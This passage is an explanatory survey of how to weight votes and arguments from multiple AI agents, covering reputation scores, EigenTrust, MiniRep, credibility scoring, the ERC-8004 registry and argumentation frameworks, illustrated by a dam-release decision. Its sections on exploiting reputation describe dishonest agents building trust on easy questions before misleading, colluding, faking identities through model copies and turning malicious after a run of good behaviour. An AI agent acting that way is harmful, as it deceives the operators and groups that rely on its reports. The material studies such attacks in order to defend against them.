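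An agent can cast a decisive vote without malfunctioning. Suppose the operator follows the three-to-two vote to hold, and the dam overtops before morning. Changing the vote of B, C or E would have led to a release, so an investigator could reasonably call any of the three decisive. B and C worked as intended and judged that a moderate chance of rain did not justify flooding the fields. Only E was malfunctioning, and the operator could have detected this before the vote by checking the time of its last reading.

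## Weighting agents by their track record

After dealing with faulty reports, the operator must decide whether to weight the remaining agents equally. D gives heavy rain a higher chance than the others do, and if D's past forecasts have been better than theirs, its report should have more influence. An agent's reputation is a score, based on its past behaviour, that sets its current influence. For independent agents answering a yes-or-no question, an exact rule converts past accuracy into influence.

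### The best weights for independent agents

Suppose the operator asks whether heavy rain will fall and counts any credence above 0.50 as a yes. D answers yes and the other four answer no. Suppose also that D has been right 90% of the time and each of the others 60%.

1. Before the vote, rain and no rain are equally likely, so the odds of rain are 1 to 1.
2. D says yes with probability 0.9 if heavy rain is coming and 0.1 if it is not. D's yes therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9.
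3. Each no from an agent with 60% accuracy divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and four of them divide the odds by 1.5⁴ = 5.06.
4. The final odds are 9/5.06, or 1.78 to 1, which is a probability of 64%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An agent with accuracy a then gets the weight

w = ln(a / (1 − a)),

and the group chooses the answer with the larger total. D's weight is 2.20 and the other four have 1.62 together, so D wins. If D had been right only 80% of the time, its weight would be 1.39 and the four would win. Without E, however, the remaining three would have only 1.22, and D would win again.

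A vote with these weights always picks the more probable answer, so no other way of counting the same votes is right more often. When D is right 90% of the time, an equal vote is right 78.6% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. When D is right 80% of the time, the equal vote is right 75.2% of the time and the weighted vote 80.5%. Following D alone would match the weighted vote in the first case and fall only 0.5 percentage points short in the second, so nearly all the gain in this group comes from knowing which agent is best.

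The weight is zero for an agent that is right half the time, and negative for one that is usually wrong, because a yes from that agent is evidence for no. The rule assumes that the agents' errors are independent, so it would overcount several copies of one model. It also assumes that each agent is equally accurate on wet and dry nights. If heavy rain falls on 10% of nights, an agent that always says no is right 90% of the time, but its answers give no information about whether it will rain heavily. The operator would also have to start from odds of heavy rain of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, which would cancel D's vote exactly.

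### Learning from known answers

In practice the operator has to estimate accuracy from a limited record. An agent that has been right on 20 nights out of 20 would get an infinite weight from the formula, although 20 nights are not enough to show that it never errs.

The Beta reputation score avoids this by starting every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes and f failures, the score is

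(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

An agent with 20 successes in 20 attempts scores 21/22, or 0.955, which gives it a finite weight of 3.04. A new agent scores 0.50 and has zero weight. The method assumes that someone can label each result a success or a failure, and that the agent's accuracy does not change.

The second assumption makes the score slow to change. An agent with 18 successes and 2 failures scores 19/22, or 0.864, and a third failure lowers its score only to 19/23, or 0.826. It would take 16 failures in a row to lower the score from 0.864 to 0.50, and E might never fail that many times in a row, because its frozen feed is right on most nights.

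Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designs a system in which agents vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base, and their older results count for less. Each agent's success and failure counts shrink by about 1% per round, so an agent that votes every round never has more than about 100 votes' worth of evidence. An idle agent keeps the same score, but its next result changes the score more. After 100 idle rounds, one failure would lower the score of the agent above from 0.864 to 0.769. Shrinking the counts faster would reduce the lag but make the scores noisier, and Johnson does not claim that 1% is the best rate.

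Multiplicative weights react faster. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, the group follows the answer with more weight behind it, and every agent that turns out to be wrong loses half its weight. Littlestone and Warmuth, who developed this as the weighted majority algorithm, proved a limit on the group's mistakes:

1. With N agents, the total weight starts at N.
2. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total, so after M group mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M.
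3. If the best agent has made m mistakes, its weight is (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total.
4. Therefore M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

If the best of five agents makes 10 mistakes, the group makes at most 29. This guarantee holds even if the agents' errors are correlated, their accuracy changes, or they conspire, but the operator must learn the true answer after every question. A smaller penalty and some randomness lower the limit. Suppose the operator follows one agent on each question, picked at random in proportion to weight, and reduces an agent's weight by a fraction η (at most half) after each error. If the best of N agents makes m mistakes, the expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + η)m + ln(N)/η. With five agents, η = 0.1 and a best agent that makes 100 mistakes, this is about 126.

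A third failure halves an agent's influence under the first version of this method, while its log-odds weight from the Beta score falls only from 1.85 to 1.56. The penalty also lasts, so if the operator repairs E's feed after ten failures, E keeps its low weight until the other agents have made mistakes too.

### Learning from other agents' ratings

When the operator has no record of outcomes, agents that have worked together can rate one another. EigenTrust, a method from file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. In Johnson's version, each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them, and ignores negative totals. The system then repeats

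t ← (1 − ε)Cᵀt + εp

until the scores in t stop changing. C holds the agents' ratings, p gives some trust to agents that an administrator has endorsed, and ε sets how much trust comes from that source in each round.

The endorsed agents limit collusion. Suppose two dishonest agents give all their trust to each other, and the honest agents mistakenly give the pair 5% of their trust. Without endorsements, the pair would eventually hold all the trust, because they receive it from the honest agents and give none back. If ε is 0.15 and the administrator has endorsed only honest agents, the pair's share settles at 22%, which is still far more than the 5% the honest agents gave them.

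EigenTrust assumes that a good performer is also a good judge of others, but an agent can be excellent at forecasting rain and poor at assessing another agent's forecast.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of people who label the same cases when the right labels are unknown. It starts with a guess at the right labels, such as the majority's choices, and estimates each person's error rates from that guess. It then revises the labels by giving more weight to the people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

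A simpler case shows why this is possible. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is true. If agents i and j agree on a share P of the questions, then

2P − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

The three pairs give three equations. If agents 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%, the agents are either 90%, 80% and 70% accurate or 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. To rule out the second solution, the operator also has to assume that most agents do better than chance.

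The method misjudges accuracy when some agents are copies of one model. Suppose agents 2 and 3 are copies with 70% accuracy that always give the same answer, and agent 1 is still 90% accurate. The same equations now give estimated accuracies of 100% for the copies and 66% for agent 1. Johnson notes that agents built on one model violate the independence that Dawid and Skene assumed.

Peer prediction tries to reward honest reporting by scoring an agent on how well its report predicts another agent's report. Suppose each agent privately sees a separate sign that may point to rain. When one agent's sign points to rain, another's does so 60% of the time, compared with 20% when the first agent's sign does not. The operator turns each report into the matching forecast of the other agent's report, 60% or 20% for rain, and scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other agent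 reported. If the other agent is honest, an agent whose sign points to rain expects a score of −0.67 for reporting it and −1.05 for hiding it.

This works only if the operator knows how the agents' signs are related and the agents aim for high scores. The agents may score higher by ignoring their evidence than by reporting honestly. With these figures, honest agents average −0.56, but agents that all say "no rain" every time score −0.22.

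The "surprisingly popular" rule asks each agent for its own answer and asks it to predict the share of agents that will give each answer. It chooses the answer that is more common than the agents predicted. Suppose D has seen a new radar image and knows that the other four agents have not. D says yes and predicts that one agent in five will say yes, while the others say no and predict that nobody will say yes. The actual share of yes answers is 20%, which is higher than the average prediction of 4%, so the rule chooses yes.

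The surprisingly popular rule works if informed agents can anticipate other agents' mistakes. In a group of five, it would also pick a broken agent's answer if nobody expected it. Johnson warns that language models with similar training may not hold the beliefs about one another that this rule and peer prediction require.

### How agents can exploit a reputation

A dishonest agent can build a good reputation by answering many easy questions correctly, then mislead the group on an important decision. The Beta score is vulnerable to this because it changes slowly and gives trivial and important questions equal weight.

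If newcomers start at 0.50, any agent with a lower score can gain by returning under a new name. Johnson's design gives newcomers the minimum weight and doesn't let them review others until they have a record, but this leaves an honest newcomer with better evidence little influence. Dishonest agents can also praise one another, try to lower a rival's score or agree to give the same wrong answer.

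Copying agents makes all of this easier. A developer can run a hundred copies of an agent almost as easily as one, and can use them for a Sybil attack, in which one operator controls many identities that look independent.

Many software agents keep no memory between tasks, so a sanction may not change what they do next. Johnson therefore argues that the system itself must enforce sanctions by limiting an agent's access.

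### MiniRep: checking the current answer as well

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, address the lag by checking each new answer before past reputation can give it influence. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree. MiniRep combines the first estimate with the answer's support among the other agents, counting each underlying model once, to get a quality score q between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the agent's historical weight by

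exp(3(q − median q) − 8r),

where r is a risk score. An answer whose quality is 0.20 above the median gets 1.8 times its historical weight if r is 0. If the system blocks an answer as suspicious, r is at least 0.90, and a further penalty leaves the agent with less than a hundred-thousandth of its historical weight, before any adjustment for quality.

The record of recent quality also falls faster after bad answers than it rises after good ones. It moves 30% of the way toward a score below its current value, but only 8% of the way toward a higher one. If an agent's record is 0.80 and its next answer scores 0.20, the record falls to 0.62. The agent then needs nine answers at 0.80 to recover half the loss.

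MiniRep also caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model. If m copies have equal weights, together they count as at most

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

times one copy. Three copies count as 1.11 agents and nine as 1.30. This is stricter than Liu's measurements would suggest, since the correlation he found between repeated answers from one model makes three answers worth 1.27 votes.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. They combined four mixes of models, four choices of which agents to corrupt, and seven attacks, which gives 112 conditions per dataset. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, in percent:

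| Test | Best other, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro (Python programs) | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions, exact set of emotions | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit (F1) | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

On MATH, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 conditions, including all 28 with seven strong agents and three weak ones. This is good evidence that checking current answers helps, but weaker evidence that MiniRep resists attack, because it was already ahead by 7.50 points when nobody attacked. Attacks lowered its score by an average of 4.80 points, compared with only 0.88 for the Beta method, its closest rival under attack.

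The other results are mixed. The 0.23-point lead on attacked programming tasks is negligible. On GoEmotions, MiniRep used a different procedure from the other methods to turn the agents' answers into a final set of emotions, so the scores do not isolate the effect of reputation.

Zhang and colleagues included two attacks in which agents behave well for the first 30 tasks and then turn malicious. In eight such tests on programming, with seven strong agents and three weak ones, MiniRep won five, tied two and lost one. It won by one to three tasks out of 100. The 112 conditions reused the same 100 tasks, so they are far from independent. The agents also answered separately, without debating.

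The comparison with EigenTrust is also weak evidence of how EigenTrust would perform in a network where agents have different experiences. The agents did not rate one another, so the researchers gave every agent the same set of ratings from a shared quality check. When all agents have the same ratings, passing trust between them has no effect.

MiniRep's cap works only if the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable where an operator manages the agents, because a registry could record each agent's model. At the dam, the operator chose all five agents and knows which models they run on. But in an open marketplace, an attacker has a reason to hide that its ten agents share a model.

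### Who keeps the score

Credibility scoring, an earlier method, divides the credit for each group answer among the agents. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a starting score such as 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward r between −1 and 1, and each agent's score changes to

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

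where η controls the speed of learning. With η = 0.2 and a reward of −1, an agent with a contribution of 0.5 falls from 0.50 to 0.45, while one with a contribution of 0.1 falls only to 0.49. A dissenter whom the group ignored therefore loses little when the group is wrong.

If the agents answer separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much the reward changes when the agent's answer is added to each possible subgroup of the others' answers. Shapley values take too many calculations when the agents talk to one another, so a language model estimates the contributions from their discussion instead.

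In tests with three adversarial agents and two honest ones, the coordinator was more accurate with the scores than without them in all but one of the reported comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, the scores raised the accuracy of a group of Qwen2.5 agents from 65.0% to 75.5%. But a plain majority vote did even better on those problems, although most of the agents were adversarial. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that some adversaries had switched to the right answer during the discussion, and they attribute the result partly to mistakes in estimating contributions.

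The method depends heavily on the model that judges the agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as judge, the Qwen group's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a judge can score the agents reliably, it might be simpler to have the judge answer the question itself.

MiniRep and credibility scoring both keep central records, so a fault in the scoring system affects every decision. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses peer-to-peer reputation instead. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the others' reliability and uses it to isolate peers that seem malicious. Agents can join or leave without a central controller, and one corrupted record does not mislead the whole network.

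The drawback of letting each agent keep its own scores is that it sees only part of the evidence. Suppose an agent works once with each of ten peers and fails eight of them. A central Beta score based on all ten results would be 3/12, or 0.25. If each peer kept its own Beta score, the eight it failed would score it 0.33 and the other two would score it 0.67. A dishonest agent could exploit this by behaving well towards the peers whose support it needs.

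At the dam, a central record is the better choice because the operator manages every agent and can check the rain forecasts against a gauge. Peer-to-peer scores make more sense when agents belong to different organisations that do not all trust the same scorekeeper.

### A public registry of reputations

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a shared system for agents whose owners have no prior relationship. The system uses a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, and has three registries. One gives agents identities, another collects feedback about them, and the third records independent checks of their work. Tasks with higher stakes would get stronger checks, so a medical diagnosis would be checked more strictly than a pizza order.

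The system went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and soon afterwards on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 items of feedback on the three chains up to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
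| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of Sybil attacks | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders or copies of a template. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three chains, so feedback was the system's only evidence of quality. The Sybil figures are estimates from patterns of behaviour, but even if they were far off, many agents would still have little genuine feedback.

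The feedback often has no common scale. Some reviewers rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and the same field can hold an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry can return a plain average, which one extreme entry can distort. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single entry of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero; the median would barely change.

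A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required agents to authorise reviewers in advance. According to the draft, Sybil attacks would still be possible. An agent could also withhold authorisation from a client likely to complain. The version now running lets any account review an agent, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators.

The designers expect users to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on the plain average, and they expect other services to rate the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those reviewer ratings do not yet exist. The registry is currently a public store of claims, so an operator who wanted to use its scores as voting weights would first have to find out which reviewers had really used the agent.

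### Value judgements have no outcome to score

A rain gauge can show the next morning whether D's forecast was good, but not whether A was right to put the loss from a release at 0.20 or C was right to put it at 0.40.

Some systems use the group's decision in place of a known outcome. In Johnson's design, an agent gains reputation when its vote matches the final decision and loses it otherwise. Suppose A votes to release in ten cases where it disagrees with the majority only about the farmland, and C votes with the majority each time. If both start with no record, A's Beta score falls to 1/12, or 0.08, while C's rises to 11/12, or 0.92. With these scores as voting weights, C counts as much as eleven agents with A's record. Log-odds weights would be worse, because A's weight would be −2.40 and its vote to release would count as a vote to hold.

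As A loses influence, the majority wins more easily, and A loses more reputation the next time it disagrees. A could recover by predicting the majority's vote and copying it. Johnson's system hides votes until every agent has committed to one, but A could still guess the result from past cases.

Matching the majority is more defensible for facts. Johnson simulated 100 agents with seven kinds of behaviour, deciding which items to accept into a knowledge base. Precision was the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance. It was 0.826 with the full system and 0.791 with a majority vote under moderate interference, and 0.807 and 0.740 under heavier interference. Reputation weights accounted for 3.2 points of precision in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Hiding the votes contributed more, at 8.2 to 8.6 points. The agents were not language models, and each item had a true quality that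 the researcher could check.

MiniRep has a weaker form of the same bias. Its quality score includes agreement with other agents, so a lone agent with a correct answer starts at a disadvantage, although the model that checks the answer can offset this. On a question about values, that model could check only whether the answer resembled those it learned to approve.

The operator can avoid much of this by scoring each agent's credence and leaving its loss from release out of the record. Scoring the advice itself by whether the night went well would be a mistake, because reasonable advice can still end badly. An operator who wants to give agents' values unequal weights needs a reason other than forecasting skill. Unequal weights also breach anonymity, the principle that a voting rule should treat all voters alike.

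### Separate scores for separate questions

An agent that forecasts rain well may be poor at predicting how far a river will spread. A single overall score would give it too much influence on questions about the river, so the operator can keep a separate score for each domain.

In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) tested a system that combines models using each model's past accuracy on the same kind of question and other features, such as how similar their answers are. The system combined three small models on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The best version beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. Similarity between answers was the most useful information, and past accuracy improved the results further. The system learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers, far more than most operators would have for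 one kind of decision.

Narrower domains leave less evidence for each score. If an agent is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 20 past cases has a standard error of 9 percentage points, while an estimate from five cases has a standard error of 18. As a compromise, an operator can start each domain score from the agent's overall record. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 overall, has been right once and wrong four times on snowmelt, and the operator gives the overall record the weight of ten cases. The snowmelt score is then (8 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 0.60. Starting instead from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would give 0.29, which is severe given only five cases.

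Separate scores can also help with the factual part of a dispute about values, such as how much land a release would flood. The operator can measure the flooded area after each release and compare it with the agents' estimates. If A expects 40 hectares, C expects 80 and releases usually flood about 75, C should have more influence on that estimate, and A may raise its loss once it accepts the larger area. If both expect 80 hectares and still report losses of 0.20 and 0.40, even a perfect record of estimating flooded areas would not show which loss is right.

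## Weighing arguments instead of counting agents

An agent that is often right can still give an unsound reason. D, for example, could have the best record of the five agents and still rely tonight on a reading that another agent has shown to be wrong. The operator can weigh the agents' arguments instead of the agents themselves. This means listing the reasons, recording in a graph which ones undermine or support which others, and using those links to determine the result. Researchers call such a graph an argumentation framework. A single agent can add an argument to the graph, and the argument should gain no weight when the other four repeat it.

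### Dung's argumentation frameworks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung described the simplest kind of framework, which contains only arguments and attacks between them. Suppose the agents at the dam produce three arguments:

- *a*: Release water, because heavy rain is likely tonight.
- *b*: Heavy rain is unlikely, because the rain feed shows none.
- *c*: That feed stopped updating at noon.

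Argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. To find the grounded extension, the operator starts with an empty set and repeatedly collects every argument that the current set defends:

1. Nothing attacks *c*, so it needs no defence. The set becomes {*c*}.
2. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, and *c* attacks *b*. The set becomes {*a*, *c*}.
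3. Another round adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

The operator accepts *a* and *c* and rejects *b*. This would be the result even if four of the five agents had put forward *b*, because *c* answers it however many agents believe it. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, write the procedure as

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ),

where Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. A framework has exactly one grounded extension, and it never contains two arguments that attack each other.

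The grounded extension can be empty. If *a* and *b* attacked each other and nobody had noticed the stopped feed, the empty set would defend neither of them, and the operator would have no verdict. Less cautious rules accept any largest set of arguments that don't attack each other and that defends its members. Here they would allow either {*a*} or {*b*}, so the operator would still have to choose.

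Every attack in Dung's framework succeeds completely unless something defeats the attacker. If *c* were only a guess that the feed had stopped, it would still eliminate *b*. The framework also cannot represent two agents who understand an argument equally well but care about it to different degrees.

### When the success of an attack depends on values

Trevor Bench-Capon, who studies legal argument, addressed the problem of values in the early 2000s. In his version, each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the value of the attacker. Suppose two arguments at the dam attack each other:

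- *p*: Release water, because overtopping would endanger people downstream. (Safety)
- *q*: Hold the water, because a release would flood the farmland. (Livelihoods)

If agent A ranks safety first, *q*'s attack on *p* fails and A accepts *p*. If agent C ranks livelihoods first, *p*'s attack fails and C accepts *q*. The agents recognise the same arguments and the same conflict between them but reach opposite conclusions.

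Bench-Capon assigns factual arguments the value of truth, which every reasonable audience must rank highest. Suppose an agent adds argument *r*, that the release would reach only fields that are already under water. This attack on *q* succeeds for both A and C, so both now accept *p*. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however it ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. Before *r* was added, both *p* and *q* were only subjectively acceptable. Four values can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the operator can check every ranking to see whether the dispute depends on values.

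A fixed ranking is too rigid for the dam, however. Agent A counts a release as a loss of 0.20, so it would release water at a 30% chance of heavy rain but not at 10%. An agent that always ranked safety above livelihoods would release it in both cases. The agents need to compare how likely the danger is and how much farmland is at stake, and the ranking leaves out both.

### Giving arguments a strength

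Graded frameworks give each argument a number between 0 and 1 instead of marking it accepted or rejected. Most of those built for language models include support as well as attack, and researchers call them quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks. Each argument starts with a base score, and a rule then adjusts the score according to the arguments that support or attack it.

The most widely used rule in this work is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published in 2016. It first combines all the attackers into one number and all the supporters into another:

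attack = 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ)
support = 1 − Π(1 − sⱼ)

Here the aᵢ are the strengths of the attackers and the sⱼ are those of the supporters. If support is greater than attack, a claim with base score τ ends at

τ + (1 − τ)(support − attack).

If attack is greater, it ends at

τ − τ(attack − support).

The calculation starts with arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works up to the claim. Suppose the claim "release water tonight" has a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6:

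| Situation | Support | Attack | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter and one attacker | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 |
| A rebuttal of strength 0.5 attacks the attacker | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75 |
| No rebuttal, but the attacker appears twice | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48 |

The rebuttal halves the attacker from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the claim. In the last row, an agent only repeats an argument already in the graph, but the claim falls below 0.5. If the operator releases only when the claim is at least 0.5, the repetition reverses the decision. Ten copies of the attacker would lower the claim to 0.40.

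The operator therefore has to merge repeated arguments before calculating anything, or several copies of one model could outvote the other agents again. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with text similarity. It drops a new argument if the wording is too close to that of arguments in the level above, and then drops near-duplicates attached to the same parent. Such a filter could drop D's argument as a copy of C's, although D expects much more rain. It can also hide evidence when two agents report the same river level from separate gauges. In that case, the operator should keep one argument but raise its base score, because the second reading is new information.

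DF-QuAD also has odd properties. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that one unopposed attacker of strength 1 reduces any claim's strength to 0, however strong it was at the start. Adding one supporter of strength 1 cancels the attack, even if there are a hundred such attackers.

The choice of rule also changes the result. Alfano and colleagues give the example of a claim that AI's effect on employment is uncertain, with a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under an Euler-based rule. All three rules lower the claim's strength, but an operator with a cut-off of 0.40 would get a different verdict under the Euler-based rule than under the other two. The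 final strength is also not a probability. A strength of 0.60 for "heavy rain will fall" does not mean a 60% chance of rain, so the operator cannot compare it with an agent's loss from release.

### Voting on the arguments

Agents can still vote in such a system, but they vote on the arguments instead of the decision. *Social Abstract Argumentation*, by Leite and Martins, extends Dung's frameworks in this way for debates on social networks. In a simple form of the method, an argument's strength is the share of votes in its favour, multiplied by (1 − s) for each attacker of strength s.

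Suppose the five agents at the dam vote on the three arguments from the start of this section, and judge each one separately:

| Argument | Votes in favour | Strength without *c* | Strength with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: Release, heavy rain is likely | 3 of 5 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12 | 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.60 |
| *b*: The feed shows no rain | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| *c*: The feed stopped at noon | 5 of 5 | – | 1.00 |

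More agents support *b* than *a*, so a plain count would favour *b*. Once all five agents have checked the time of the last reading and accepted *c*, the result reverses, although none has changed its vote on *a* or *b*. This happens because the votes only set the starting strengths, and the graph determines the verdict.

Agents may accept an argument and still doubt that it undermines another. *Extending Social Abstract Argumentation with Votes on Attacks* (Egilmez, Leite and Martins, 2014) lets participants vote on attacks as well as arguments. If only three of the five agents thought that the feed being stopped since noon was a good reason to dismiss *b*, the attack would have a weight of 0.6. Argument *b* would then keep a strength of 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, and *a* would end at about 0.41.

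Copies of one model can distort votes on arguments too. Impossibility results from social choice theory also limit how separate votes on connected arguments can be combined.

### Graphs built from language models' answers

ArgLLMs, introduced in 2025, use a language model to write arguments for and against a claim and give each argument a base score. A method called DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and the claim counts as true if its strength exceeds a threshold. A person who disagrees with the verdict can see the arguments behind it and change their scores. The basic method uses one model to argue both sides, but the same calculation works on arguments from several agents.

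Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, tested a successor that can also return "uncertain". A claim counts as false if its strength is at most 1/3, true if it is at least 2/3, and uncertain in between. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 750 claims divided equally among the three labels, and on 1,746 real-world claims from a dataset called AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC figures average the accuracy for each label, because most of its claims are false:

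| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no extra training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Argument graph, model's own scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Argument graph with a trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Without training, the model did worse when it argued through a graph than when it answered directly. After the scorer was trained, the graph did better than the untrained direct answer. Against the best trained direct answers, it was 1.8 points ahead on one test and 2.5 points behind on the other. The graph's clearest benefit is therefore that people can inspect how it reached a verdict. But the verdict depends on the rule as well as the arguments. With these thresholds, the claim about AI and employment would count as false under DF-QuAD and uncertain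 under the other two rules.

ARGORA comes closer to a group of agents. Three language-model experts each give an answer, and the system builds a separate graph of supporting and attacking arguments for each one. A coordinating model sets the base scores, DF-QuAD calculates the final strengths, and the strongest answer wins unless a separate check overrides it. Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o mini against single answers and majority votes of three, with two different prompts for each:

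| Test | Best of the four baselines | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Assigning people to teams | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Tracking where objects are | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82.2% | 81.6% |

ARGORA beat the best baseline on four tests, tied on one and trailed on two. The gap on GPQA Diamond is a single question out of 198. The gain on TruthfulQA is the most convincing, perhaps because the experts' objections expose popular misconceptions. But the baselines included no discussion, so the gain could come from the discussion rather than the graph.

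The override uses a language model that reads the discussion but not the graph and gives its confidence in each answer. If those confidence scores favor another answer strongly enough, and deleting one link in the graph would make that answer win, the system can switch to it. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in either direction.

ARGORA can also measure how much each argument mattered by deleting its link and recalculating the result. In the DF-QuAD example, the claim ended at 0.60. Without the attacker it would have reached 0.90, and without the supporter it would have fallen to 0.20, so the supporter had the larger effect. The dam's operator can use this to quickly find which reading to check before acting. This method explains the calculation, but not why a model gave the supporter 0.8.

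Jin and colleagues also wrote a fake report of a ransomware attack with four inconsistencies planted in it. ARGORA, running on three copies of the small Qwen3-14B, detected all four and classified the report as fake. A single copy of Qwen3-14B classified it as real, as did GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used only this one fake report, so a system that classified every report as fake would also have passed.

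### Mixed results on debates and evidence

The comparison by Han and colleagues is less favourable to ArgLLMs. They collected 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real discussions, such as which side won a debate or whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the petitioner. Their main language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they also used a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text:

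| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.6% |
| Language model asked directly | 74.4% |
| Vote of five answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg (Han and colleagues' method) | 78.4% |

Qnt-Arg builds its graph from the perspectives of the people who took part in the discussion, and scores each argument separately from its link to the argument it supports or attacks. Most of its accuracy comes from the claim's base score, which is the decision model's own probability. With a neutral base score of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as asking the language model directly. Adding the graph to the decision model raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 31 questions.

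The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones. An operator with a confident and well-calibrated direct answer may therefore be better off keeping that answer. But the formula seems to work better than a language model at reaching a verdict from an existing graph. A language model given the same arguments, links and scores reached only 75.1%.

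Han and colleagues used Dung's grounded extension for another task, checking claims against web pages that contradict one another. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below it and a correction elsewhere said vomiting had caused a tear. A decision model rated the article at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the article defeated the headline, and the language model changed its answer from yes to no, which was correct.

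With ten passages per claim, the grounded extension accepted every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so this method often contributed nothing. When the researchers used it only in the remaining cases, it beat the same language model given only the passages by 0.2 to 3.1 points. They conclude that the graph has to suit the task, and their results support that conclusion better than they support any one design.

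### AgentAuditor: comparing agents where they part ways

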